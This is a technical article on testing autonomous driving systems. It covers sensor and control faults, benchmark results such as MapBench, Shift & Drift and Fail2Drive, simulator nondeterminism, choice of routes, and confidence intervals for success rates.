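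Position errors matter most to systems that drive with a map, because the car uses its estimated position to work out where the mapped lanes are. An offset of half a metre moves every lane line by half a metre. A heading error moves distant lane lines more than near ones. If the estimated heading is wrong by one degree, a lane line 30 metres away appears 30 × sin(1°) = 0.52 metres out of place, and one 60 metres away is out by more than a metre. *D2HDMap* (2026), which presents a method for online mapping aided by an existing map, notes that some earlier methods trained with only small position offsets and no rotation. A test that also left out rotation would miss the errors that grow with distance.

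An outdated map causes a different kind of mismatch from a wrong position estimate. When the position estimate is wrong, all the mapped lines are offset from the camera image in a consistent way, which gives the system a chance to notice and correct the error. When road workers have repainted one lane, only a single mapped line is wrong. Testers can reproduce this by moving one lane divider by a metre on the car's map, leaving the simulated road unchanged, and checking whether the car follows the paint.

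How long a sensor fault lasts can matter as much as how severe it is. Suppose a camera takes 20 frames per second and loses 10% of them at random. The chance that a given run of ten frames is missing is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, so the car almost never goes long without an image. A loose cable that interrupts the camera for half a second removes ten frames in a row. At 50 km/h, the car travels about seven metres in that time without a new image.

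### Setting the severity

Most benchmarks use numbered severity levels, but a higher level doesn't always make the test harder. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 camera and lidar disturbances to recordings, then used many of them on a real car. The camera disturbances had five levels and the lidar disturbances had three. In the recordings, the steering error rose steadily with the level for about three quarters of the camera disturbances. For the rest, it stayed flat, peaked at a middle level or followed some other pattern.

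This affected the road tests, where the researchers started at the highest level and tried a lower one only after a failure. In the recordings, a filter that reduces the image to outlines had caused larger steering errors at its lower levels. The car passed with this filter at level 5, so the researchers never tested those lower levels on the road. Their procedure saves a lot of driving, but testers should first check that each disturbance makes driving harder as its level rises.

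Another option is to measure how much of the sensor data the fault destroys. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, give each pixel a damage value between 0 (untouched) and 1 (destroyed), and define severity as:

K = 100 × average damage over all pixels

K measures the amount of damage to an image, so mud that completely hides a fifth of the image has K = 20. The training settings range from 5 to 30 for mud, from 23 to 68 for motion blur, and from 1 to 7 for colour errors. K does not measure how important the damage is, so a splash of mud over the sky has the same K as an equally large splash over a traffic light.

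Sensor faults with similar names can differ between studies. In Tao and colleagues' fault list, a camera flare produces a few overexposed spots. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), which tests a driving agent in CARLA, glare whitens the whole frame. A system could pass one test and fail the other.

Physical units are easier to interpret. For their fast lidar weather models, Lambertenghi and colleagues calculate the chance that a point at distance d survives:

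P(d) = e^(−αd)

With α = 0.02 per metre, 82% of points remain at 10 metres and 37% at 50 metres. This shortcut replaces detailed weather models, which were too slow to run on the car. One snow model took about 35 seconds per lidar scan, while the limit was 0.2 seconds. If a disturbance takes longer to compute than the interval between scans, it also delays the data, and the tester can't tell whether the snow or the delay caused a failure.

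### Map accuracy under corrupted sensors

Early benchmarks measured how corrupted sensors affect perception. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presented MapBench, which tests networks that draw an HD map from live sensor data. It covers 31 networks and variants, and 29 types of corruption: eight for cameras, eight for lidar and 13 for systems that use both. MapBench applies each type at three severities to recordings from the nuScenes validation set.

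MapBench reports how much accuracy a network keeps:

resilience rate = average accuracy over the three severities ÷ accuracy on clean data

The eight camera-only networks kept between 41% and 57% of their accuracy (mean average precision), averaged over the corruption types. Snow reduced accuracy the most because it hides the road markings.

Networks that combine camera and lidar data can depend heavily on one of the two sensors. On clean data, HIMap scored 74.3 points and MapTR scored 62.5. When all camera images were blacked out, HIMap fell to 5.4 points and MapTR to 22.5, although both still had clean lidar data.

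We can't tell from these results how a car would drive. A missing crosswalk on an empty street may have no effect, while a lane boundary in the wrong place for two seconds could put the car on the pavement. *Safety2Drive* (2025) also scores object detectors under environmental corruptions, although its scenarios run in CARLA, where a complete system could drive through them.

Open-loop collision rates aren't much better as a measure of robustness. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports a test in which a planner received blank camera images. Its collision rate on nuScenes rose from 0.09% to 1.83%, and its average path error rose from 0.59 to 2.76 metres. The planner never controlled a car in this test, so a collision rate below 2% doesn't show that it could drive safely without camera input.

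Here too, a planner's starting score affects how robust it appears. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) compares planners by how much their collision rates rise under corruption. One of them, OpenEMMA, appears fairly robust on this measure because its collision rate was already high with clean sensors.

### Driving with corrupted sensors

Closed-loop results under corrupted sensors are hard to find. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* tests a method for filtering out bad inputs on three CARLA tasks, including a right turn and a stop sign, and reports that the agent performed better with the filter than without it. Two studies from 2026, one in CARLA and one on a real road, give more detail.

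Tao and colleagues used Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes that average 1.5 kilometres. For each route, they picked one camera fault and one lidar fault at random, then applied one or both to every frame. They compared four other systems with their own, VG-SAF, which estimates how reliable each part of the sensor data is and gives damaged parts less weight. The table gives average driving scores over three runs.

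| System | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 | – | – |
| Lidar only | – | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors with fixed equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

A second sensor doesn't automatically help. When the camera was corrupted, the equal-weight system still had clean lidar data but scored no better than the camera-only system.

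With both sensors corrupted, TransFuser kept driving when it should have been more cautious. It completed 77% of each route on average, but its infraction multiplier was only 0.34, slightly worse than two vehicle collisions would give under the older CARLA rules. A system that detected the corruption and stopped would have completed less of the route and probably caused less harm.

The study doesn't report scores with clean sensors, so we can't calculate how many points each system lost to the faults. VG-SAF had also trained on the 13 types of fault that the test used, although with different routes and random seeds. Its lead is therefore weak evidence that it would cope with an unfamiliar fault.

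Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h on a 450-metre public street with parked cars, three curves and no lane markings. In one set of tests, a neural network steered using camera images. In the other, a modular system used lidar to find obstacles and plan a path around them. The researchers altered the live sensor data before it reached the driving software.

Errors in the recordings were a poor guide to what happened on the street, as these examples show.

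| Disturbance | Effect in the recordings | Result on the street at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic raindrops, camera | Average squared steering error 0.80 | Completed the route |
| Filter that removes gradual shading, camera | Average squared steering error 0.10 | Collided after 96% of the route |
| Randomly deleted points, lidar | 74% of detections kept | Completed the route |
| Missing beams, lidar | 75% of detections kept | Collided |
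| Noise on points from other vehicles, lidar | 97% of detections kept | Collided |

Timing probably explains part of the mismatch for the lidar system. The researchers saw vehicles briefly disappear from the detections. Such gaps barely change an average over the whole drive, but a gap at the wrong moment can make the planner steer towards a parked car.

Across all the camera tests, steering error in the recordings had a correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the street. None of the five worst camera settings in the recordings were among the five worst on the street. Recordings can help testers find disturbances worth trying, but they can't show that a disturbance is harmless.

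These results come from one car on one short street that the camera network had trained on. They show that the two kinds of test can disagree, but not how often they would disagree elsewhere.

Closed-loop tests also need a rule for runs that end early. If the car gets stuck or leaves its route, Sahu and colleagues keep the run and the score it earned. If the simulator crashes, they repeat the run with the same settings and seed. Without such a rule, a tester might discard the runs in which a sensor fault did the most damage.

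### Errors between the command and the car

In the noise track of *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro and colleagues add two types of noise to the planner's acceleration and steering-rate commands.

White noise is a new random number at every simulation step, with no connection to the one before:

applied command = planner's command + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²)

N(0, σ²) is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. After an error to the left, the next error is equally likely to be to the left or the right, so the errors partly cancel.

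Persistent noise carries over from step to step. The researchers generate it with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk that a steady pull keeps bringing back towards a fixed average:

next error = current error + θ(μ − current error)Δt + σ√Δt × ε

Here ε is a fresh random number with standard deviation 1, Δt is the length of a step in seconds, μ is the long-term average and θ is the strength of the pull. The researchers set μ to zero and θ to 2 per second. The correlation between two errors τ seconds apart is e^(−2τ), which is 37% after half a second and 2% after two seconds.

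Both types of noise use the same three values of σ.

| Level | σ for steering rate | σ for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| High | 0.3 | 1.5 |

White noise is measured in radians per second for steering and metres per second squared for acceleration, so the high steering setting is a typical error of about 17 degrees per second. Canevaro and colleagues present these settings as a standard stress test rather than a model of any particular faulty part.

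The next table gives the Val14 scores in the planners' home cities with non-reactive traffic. Each score under noise is an average over three seeds.

| Planner | No noise | White, low | White, middle | White, high | Persistent, low | Persistent, middle | Persistent, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.87 | 93.31 | 92.23 | 88.40 | 93.19 | 92.39 | 87.08 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 90.92 | 87.21 | 76.46 | 88.49 | 80.05 | 70.45 |
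| PLUTO | 92.88 | 90.39 | 79.77 | 67.87 | 87.76 | 72.08 | 63.39 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 87.22 | 77.52 | 63.40 | 84.31 | 68.03 | 52.90 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 83.02 | 68.83 | 51.97 | 79.29 | 54.46 | 42.69 |

At the highest level of persistent noise, CaRL lost 7% of its score, PDM-Closed 24%, PLUTO 32%, the Diffusion Planner 41% and PlanTF 49%. In one example, the Diffusion Planner drifted from the lane centre over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed in its lane.

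The imitation planners had trained with artificially displaced positions, so they had some practice at recovering. Canevaro and colleagues again attribute CaRL's lead to its reinforcement learning, although it is the only planner in the test trained that way.

Scores at the high noise levels vary considerably between seeds. The standard deviation for the Diffusion Planner is 7.5 points under both types of noise. Its score clearly drops a lot, but three seeds aren't enough to measure the drop precisely.

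### Why equal σ is not equal difficulty

All five planners scored lower under high persistent noise than under high white noise. Canevaro and colleagues conclude that imitation planners in particular can't recover from errors that last for several frames. But the two types of noise have only the value of σ in common, and σ has a different meaning in each formula.

For white noise, σ is the typical size of the error at any moment. For persistent noise, it controls how much new randomness enters, and the typical size depends on θ as well:

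typical size of persistent noise = σ ÷ √(2θ) = σ ÷ √4 = σ ÷ 2

At any one moment, the persistent error is therefore only about half as large. Its effect builds up because successive errors tend to point the same way. If nothing corrected the car, the total error after a long time T would have these standard deviations:

white noise: σ√(T × Δt)

persistent noise: (σ ÷ θ)√T

ratio of persistent to white: 1 ÷ (θ√Δt)

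The ratio depends on the length of a simulation step, Δt, which Canevaro and colleagues don't give. They say nuPlan's logs contain 20 frames per second, so Δt is 0.05 seconds if the simulator takes a step for each frame and 0.1 seconds if it takes one for every other frame.

| | Step of 0.1 s | Step of 0.05 s |
|---|---|---|
| Size at one moment, persistent ÷ white | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Accumulated error, persistent ÷ white | 1.6 | 2.2 |

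With 0.1-second steps, high white noise would typically change the car's speed by about 1.8 metres per second over a 15-second scenario, and high persistent noise would change it by nearly 3. The deviations in the simulation are smaller because the planner keeps correcting these errors.

No single adjustment of σ makes the tests equal. The persistent noise would need twice the σ to match the size at one moment, but a σ about 37% lower to match the accumulated error with steps of 0.1 seconds.

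The published scores allow a rough comparison of the two noise types at similar accumulated error. With steps of 0.1 seconds, error accumulates slightly faster under the middle level of persistent noise (0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.100) than under the high level of white noise (0.3 × √0.1 = 0.095). All five planners still scored slightly higher under the persistent noise. The Diffusion Planner, for example, scored 68.0 against 63.4. With steps of 0.05 seconds, error would accumulate about 50% faster under the persistent noise than under the white noise, but the scores under persistent noise would still be higher.

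The extra loss in the original comparison may therefore come from the larger accumulated error, and the results don't show that persistence itself is harder to handle. Testers comparing noise types should report the step length and match the types on a stated quantity, such as how far each would push an uncorrected car off course in five seconds.

### Combining disturbances

Faults often occur together. A storm can blur the camera and remove lidar points while wind pushes the car, and any of this can happen in an unfamiliar city. The results so far show that testing each fault separately and adding up the losses doesn't predict their combined effect.

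Canevaro and colleagues also ran the noise tests in the new cities. The table compares the measured scores under high persistent noise with the scores we would expect if the losses from the new cities and from noise were additive.

| Planner | Points lost to noise at home | Points lost to noise in new cities | Expected score with both | Measured score with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 6.8 | 3.9 | 65.8 | 68.6 |
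| PDM-Closed | 22.4 | 7.1 | 25.7 | 40.9 |
| PLUTO | 29.5 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 29.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 37.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 30.0 |
| PlanTF | 41.6 | 10.9 | −7.6 | 23.1 |

Noise lowered every planner's score less in the new cities than on familiar streets. Many scenarios in the new cities already scored zero without noise, so noise couldn't lower their scores further. The scoring limits there are also looser and allow some deviations that would count as failures on familiar streets. The smaller drop therefore doesn't mean that unfamiliar streets make planners more robust to noise.

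MapBench includes similar combinations of camera and lidar faults. With a camera crash, in which some of the cameras stop working, MapTR's accuracy fell from 62.5 to 39.1. The next table adds a lidar fault to the camera crash and includes two predictions of the combined effect. Both use MapTR's results under each fault alone. One adds the two losses in accuracy, and the other multiplies the shares of accuracy MapTR kept.

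| Lidar fault added to the camera crash | Adding the losses predicts | Multiplying the shares predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing laser returns | 31.7 | 34.5 | 38.6 |
| Interference from other lidars | 18.1 | 26.0 | 22.7 |
| Data from a different lidar | 16.2 | 24.8 | 20.8 |

Adding the losses overestimates the damage in all three cases. Multiplying the shares overestimates it in the first case and underestimates it in the other two. Once the cameras had failed, the missing returns did almost no further harm, while the other two faults removed data that MapTR had come to rely on.

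A tester therefore needs four sets of runs on the same routes: one without faults, one with each fault alone, and one with both. From these, the tester can calculate how far the combined effect departs from simple addition:

interaction = score with both − score with A − score with B + score with neither

A negative result means the faults do more damage together than their separate losses suggest, and a positive result means they do less. However, a score close to zero can produce a positive result by itself.

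The score without faults is needed to tell whether two faults interact. In Tao and colleagues' tests, TransFuser scored 32.1 and 36.4 with one fault at a time and 24.5 with both. If it scored 44 without faults, the combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses, so there is no interaction. If it scored higher than 44, the two faults together did less damage than that sum, and if it scored lower, they did more.

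### Faults that don't average out

Independent random noise is easy to generate, but many real faults stay the same from one moment to the next. A system that averages its readings can pass a test with large independent errors and still fail with a small constant one. Suppose the position estimate has a typical error of 30 centimetres. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 readings reduces the error to 30 ÷ √25 = 6 centimetres. If the estimate is always 30 centimetres too far to the left, averaging changes nothing, and the car drives 30 centimetres off its intended path.

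*D2HDMap* reports that studies typically simulate position errors with Gaussian noise. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) adds two more realistic patterns. In one, the position estimate drifts steadily away from the true position while the car has no satellite signal, then jumps back when the signal returns. In the other, the estimate wanders smoothly around the true position. The jump is worth testing separately because if the car suddenly appears to be a metre to one side of its lane, the planner may steer sharply even though the car was driving correctly.

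Mud on a camera lens hides the same part of the view until someone cleans it off, so a pedestrian behind it may stay hidden until the car or the pedestrian moves. Random pixel noise, by contrast, leaves the pedestrian partly visible in every frame, and a network that combines several frames can recover much of the detail. To test the effect of mud, testers should keep the patch in one place for the whole route, then repeat the route with the patch somewhere else.

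Lambertenghi and colleagues also drove with real mud and water on the windscreen. The original camera network completed none of these six runs, three with mud and three with raindrops, although it had completed a route with synthetic raindrops at the highest level. The comparison is not exact, because the runs with real drops used the full street and the synthetic test used only part of it. After further training on images with synthetic disturbances, the network completed all six runs. Training on synthetic faults can evidently help a system handle real ones, even when passing a test with synthetic faults is weak evidence that it can do so.

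Even the persistent noise in *Shift & Drift* is too brief for some of the faults it is meant to represent. Canevaro and colleagues mention crosswinds and misaligned wheels, but their noise averages zero and largely fades within two seconds. That resembles gusts, whereas a misaligned wheel pulls the same way for the whole drive. A tester could add such a pull by setting the noise's mean, μ, to a small nonzero value, then raise it in steps until the car leaves its lane.

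## Checking reliability across start points and routes

A success rate is an average over the start points, destinations and repetitions the tester chose. The same driving system can score differently with other choices, and even 100 well-chosen runs leave a margin of error of several percentage points.

### Choosing start points and destinations

The simplest method for choosing test routes gives every metre of road on the map the same chance of becoming a start point or a destination. A second method draws trips in proportion to expected demand, which can be estimated from records of taxi rides, for example. The third, stratified sampling, sorts routes into groups by features such as length, junction type, speed limit and number of turns, then draws a set number from each group.

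| Method | What the average estimates | Failures it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the road network | Success between two arbitrary places | Failures at junctions and other spots that take up little road |
| By expected demand | Success for a typical passenger | Failures on trips that few people request |
| Equal numbers per stratum | Success in each kind of situation | Failures that depend on a feature the tester didn't use for sorting |

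Recordings of ordinary driving have the same weakness as demand sampling, because people drive straight ahead most of the time. *MOVER* (2026) presents a learned planner and tests it open-loop on 5,119 moments from nuScenes. The navigation command was to go straight in 87% of these moments and to turn left in only 286. The planned position three seconds ahead was off by an average of 0.97 metres when going straight and 1.38 metres in left turns. If the error in left turns doubled, the overall average of about 1.02 metres would rise by only 8 centimetres.

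Stratified sampling reveals such weaknesses, and the tester can still calculate the average for a typical passenger. In this hypothetical test, the tester does 100 runs on each type of route.

| Type of route | Share of expected trips | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No difficult junction | 70% | 99% |
| Left turn across traffic | 25% | 92% |
| Roundabout | 5% | 60% |

Weighting each success rate by its share of trips gives 0.70 × 99 + 0.25 × 92 + 0.05 × 60 = 95.3%. If the tester had drawn all 300 runs in proportion to demand, only about 15 would have included a roundabout. About six of those would have failed, and they would be easy to overlook among about 14 failures overall.

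The number of test runs grows quickly as features are added. Four distance bands, five junction types, three speed limits and three numbers of turns make 180 combinations, so ten runs of each would take 1,800 runs. A smaller design can include every value of every feature often enough without covering every combination. Distance should be one of the features, since the Manhattan model went wrong mostly on trips much longer than those in its training data.

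### The car's state at the start

A start point also needs a lane position, a speed and a heading. If every run begins with the car stationary, centred in its lane and pointing straight ahead, the test shows little about whether the system can recover from a bad position. A tester could instead start the car in the centre of the lane or half a metre to either side, with a heading error of −5, 0 or +5 degrees, and either stationary, at half the speed limit or at the limit. This gives 27 start states for each place. A system that uses past sensor data also needs a few seconds of earlier data consistent with the start state before it takes control.

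In some start states, no driving system could avoid a collision. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop on a dry road, even if it brakes immediately and as hard as it can. If the simulator places it ten metres behind a stationary lorry with no room to steer round, the test design causes the collision. Testers should use calculations to find and remove such cases before they test any system, because removing them afterwards makes it tempting to excuse real failures.

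The positions and speeds of other vehicles matter too. *Dynasto* (2026), a method that searches for failures in simulated traffic, uses reinforcement learning to control the other vehicles. It found about 22% more groups of similar failures when it also searched over the scene's initial conditions.

### Ten starts in each of ten unseen places

In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested a planner from a fixed set of start states. They divided parts of the Italian city of Parma into 50 areas, called scenarios. They trained the planner on simulated traffic in 40 of these, which contain only city streets, junctions and roundabouts. The other ten are in separate parts of the map and contain motorway sections and city streets new to the planner.

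The planner receives an overhead picture of the road, its route and the surrounding traffic, and outputs acceleration and curvature (how sharply to turn) for the next 3.2 seconds. It produces these controls by flow matching, in which the network starts with a neutral sequence of controls and refines it in a few small steps, ten in the main version. The car carries out only the first control, and the planner then repeats the process, 20 times per second.

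During training, the researchers randomized positions, speeds and the aggressiveness of other drivers. For the test, they fixed ten start states in each scenario, which gave 400 runs in familiar places and 100 in unseen ones.

| Measure | 40 familiar scenarios | 10 unseen scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 3.75% | 2.75% |
| Runs that stayed on the drivable area | 93.75% | 98% |
| Average share of the route completed | 98.12% | 98.32% |

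The planner did slightly better in the unseen places, which Ceresini and colleagues attribute mainly to the motorways. These have fewer junctions, no sharp turns and fewer close encounters with other vehicles. We therefore can't judge from the average how the planner handled unfamiliar city streets, and separate results for motorways and streets would be much more informative. The researchers also saw in their videos that the car had more trouble staying in the centre of its lane at motorway speeds, a weakness that isn't reflected in the scores.

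The 2.75% collision rate for the unseen scenarios must come from a number of runs other than 100, such as 11 collisions in 400, because each collision in 100 runs would add a full percentage point. If the true count was three in 100, the 95% interval would extend from about 1% to 8%. That range includes the 3.75% rate from the familiar places, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Many of the collisions also had little to do with the planner. The simulator sometimes placed a fast vehicle directly behind the test car, and that vehicle did not brake hard enough. Other drivers cut in without leaving enough room. Ceresini and colleagues consider them largely unavoidable. Recording who caused each collision, as nuPlan does, would separate these collisions from the planner's mistakes.

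Fixed starts are useful for comparing two versions of a planner because both face the same situations. But developers who test against the same 100 starts for months may tune the planner to them. A second set, redrawn for each major version, gives a better estimate of general reliability.

### Why one run per route is not enough

The Parma test always begins from the same controls and start states, and Ceresini and colleagues describe its scenarios as fully reproducible, so repeating a run would add no information. In CARLA, however, runs of the same route with the same random seed can end differently.

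Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, repeated CARLA scenarios in which the actions of cars and pedestrians were fixed. Their positions still deviated from the average by up to 59 centimetres, and a difference of even a few centimetres can determine whether a car scrapes an obstacle. The deviations stayed within one centimetre only when the computer ran at 75% of its capacity or less and the researchers ended the simulation at the first collision. CARLA runs on a game engine, which splits its calculations among many processors to run faster. These calculations can finish in a different order each time, so rounding produces slightly different results.

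In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin measured how often a simulated test's outcome changes when the test is repeated. They repeatedly ran the driving system TransFuser++ on the 220 short routes of Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark. The outcome changed between repetitions on 43.6% of the routes. Collisions with other vehicles were among the most affected results. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driving system, the outcome changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

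The studies differ on when the runs diverge. Bulat and colleagues repeated one scenario five times with the same seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. Their runs matched exactly until a collision, whereas Osikowicz and colleagues saw considerable variation within the first ten seconds of driving. Hardware, computer load or driving software could explain the difference between the studies, so testers should measure the variation on their own equipment by running a few routes several times without changing anything.

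The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each. At that rate, driving 100 routes five times each would take one computer about four and a half days.

Repeated runs can show whether failures are spread across routes or concentrated on a few, which an overall average hides. Suppose two systems each drive 100 routes five times and succeed in 90% of runs. System A has a 10% chance of failing on every run, whatever the route, while System B always fails on the same ten routes. The table gives the expected results.

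| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Routes with five successes | 59 | 90 |
| Routes with five failures | 0 | 10 |

System B's operator could avoid the ten bad routes while developers look for the cause, but System A could fail on any route. A test report should therefore give the success rate for each route, the share of routes the system completed every time and the results on the worst routes, as well as the average.

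The tester has to report the number of runs per route with these figures. With ten runs per route instead of five, the share of routes on which System A always succeeds would fall from 59% to 35% for the same system. The worst-scoring routes also look harder than they are, because some of them scored low by chance. System A would succeed in three or fewer of its five runs on about eight routes, even though all the routes are equally hard. To find out which routes are really hard, the tester should rerun the worst ones and judge them only on the new results.

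### Variation between trained copies

Training a network also involves chance, for example in its initial values and the order of its training data. Two copies trained in the same way can therefore drive differently, and repeated runs of one copy do not measure this variation.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports a repeat of an experiment in MetaDrive with newly trained copies of the same policy. Averaged over all copies, the rate of catastrophic failures changed by about 7 to 8 percentage points at each of three difficulty levels. On the easy level, individual copies failed in 8% to 50% of runs. On the hard level, this policy and a competing method differed by 12.2 points, which the study describes as comparable to the variation between repetitions.

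If separately trained copies of a system typically differ from their average by ten points, testing only one copy leaves that much uncertainty about the average, however many routes it drives. Testing five copies and averaging their results reduces the uncertainty to 10 ÷ √5 ≈ 4.5 points. CORAL's 99% success rate in Town05, for instance, comes from a single training run, so it is stronger evidence about that copy than about the method.

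Whether this variation matters depends on the question. A company that releases one trained copy needs to know how that copy performs over many routes and runs. A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another has to train several copies with each method. Khanzada and Kwon follow this rule. They ran each of their five copies 60 times in each new town, but calculated their confidence intervals from five results per town, one per copy, instead of from all 300 runs.

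The random choice of routes also adds some variation. Each of the 60 runs used one of six routes drawn at random, so a route would come up ten times on average, but often only seven or as many as 13. A copy that got the hardest route more often than another would have a worse average as a result. Running each route exactly ten times would have removed this difference without adding any runs.

*MOVER* compares three trained copies of its planner with three of a simpler version on the same 220 Bench2Drive routes. Across the three pairs of copies, its planner completed two, one and five more routes than the simpler version. The average gain is 1.21 points, with a 95% interval from −1.13 to 3.55. Winning all three pairs is weak evidence, because if the two versions were equally good, one of them would do so a quarter of the time. *MOVER* describes the result as consistent in direction but statistically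 unresolved.

Testers should use separate random seeds for training and for choosing the test data. *DriveDNA* (2026), a study of how to recognise drivers by their style, initially used one seed for both, and one model had an advantage of 1.16 on a statistical score. When the researchers fixed the test data and reran the same training seed, the advantage shrank to 0.07, so nearly all of it had come from the choice of test data.

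Some benchmarks give a trained model the same score on every run. *CLOVER* (2026) notes this about NAVSIM, a planning benchmark based on recorded driving. Variation in scores then comes mainly from training, so testing several separately trained copies of a model is more useful than testing one copy several times.

### What 100 runs can show

A system that completes 100 runs without a failure may still have a failure rate above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate p at which a flawless test would happen only 5% of the time:

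(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 3.0%

With 95% confidence, the system therefore fails in at most about 3% of such runs. For larger tests, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If ten runs start in the same place, they share its junctions, signs and lane markings, and a system that handles one of them will probably handle the others. Statisticians account for this by calculating an effective number of runs:

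effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per place, and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same place, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). The next table applies this to 100 runs without a failure, assuming ρ = 0.5.

| Places | Runs per place | Effective number of runs | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
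| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 50 | 2 | 67 | 4.4% |
| 25 | 4 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 15% |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 27% |

Ceresini and colleagues used ten starts in each of ten places. At this correlation, those 100 runs would provide only about as much information as 18 independent runs. Spreading the same number of runs over 50 places would provide as much as 67. When the number of runs is fixed, adding new places is usually better than adding more starts in the same ones.

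The limits are approximate, and the correlation of 0.5 is only an assumption. Testers can't estimate the true correlation from a test without failures, because every run has the same result. They have to estimate it from earlier tests or report the limit for several possible correlations. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit for ten places would be 5.5% instead of 15%.

Overlapping results cause the same problem in open-loop tests. On nuScenes, *MOVER* counted 18 predicted collisions for its planner and 29 for the simpler version. If the collisions were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time. But consecutive moments come from the same scene, and one bad path can count as a collision at one, two and three seconds, so the evidence that the planners differ is weaker than this figure implies.

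Repeating a test doesn't add evidence about new places. *Language2Drive* (2026), which tests whether driving systems follow spoken-style instructions, counts each matched pair of instructions as one unit, however many times the researchers rephrase or repeat them.

### From 200 metres to ten kilometres

A success rate of 99% sounds high, but a typical trip is much longer than a typical test route. The routes in Fail2Drive average 219 metres, and a ten-kilometre trip contains about 45.7 stretches of that length. If the system had an independent 99% chance of success on each, its chance of completing the trip would be:

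0.99^45.7 = 63%

The real figure would probably be higher, because benchmark designers build most short routes around a difficult situation, while much of a real trip is uneventful. If only a tenth of the stretches were as hard as the test routes and the rest caused no failures, the system would complete 96% of its trips. Failures also tend to cluster, so fewer trips contain a failure than the formula predicts. For example, a system that can't handle wet roads may fail several times on one rainy trip and never on a dry one.

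Short runs can also overestimate reliability on long trips. Every short run begins with the car in a good position, while on a long trip the effects of a mistake carry over to the next junction. Position errors can build up, and difficulties that the short routes present separately may occur together. To estimate reliability over ten kilometres, a tester should include some ten-kilometre routes and use the short ones to find the causes of failures.

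Infractions also add up over a longer route and lower the driving score, so scores from routes of different lengths are not comparable, even under the same version of CARLA's rules. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses a normalised score for its longest routes to avoid this effect.

### Comparing two success rates

To find out whether a change in the road really lowered a success rate, a tester compares the drop with its margin of error. If the two sets of runs are independent, the 95% margin is:

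margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and n is the number of routes in each set. Gerstenecker and colleagues used 100 pairs of routes, which gives the following results for two of their systems.

| System | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Drop in points | 95% margin | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 12.6 | 11.7 to 36.9 |
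| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 13.8 | −7.8 to 19.8 |

SimLingo's drop is well outside the margin of error, but Orion's could be due to chance, and its interval includes a small improvement. Each system drove every route three times. Runs on the same route aren't independent, so treating the total as 300 independent runs would overstate the evidence. Even if they were independent, Orion's margin would be eight points, which is still larger than its drop.

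These margins don't account for the pairing. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, so a junction that is difficult on one is usually difficult on the other. A paired test removes this shared difficulty by using only the pairs with different results. The table gives three hypothetical ways a system could fall from 52 to 46 successes, with one run per route.

| Succeeds only on the ordinary route | Succeeds only on the changed route | 95% margin for the drop | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
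|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pairs | 0 pairs | 4.7 points | 3% |
| 8 pairs | 2 pairs | 6.1 points | 11% |
| 26 pairs | 20 pairs | 13.2 points | 46% |

The last column comes from McNemar's test, which assumes that if the change had no effect, each pair with different results would be equally likely to favour either route. Six out of six in the same direction would be fairly strong evidence of a real drop, while a 26 to 20 split would be almost no evidence. The overall success rates are identical in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires the results for each route.

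With three runs per route, the tester can calculate the success rate on each route, subtract one rate from the other within each pair, and average the 100 differences. The standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √100. Benchmark authors could let anyone do this by publishing the route, seed and result of each run.

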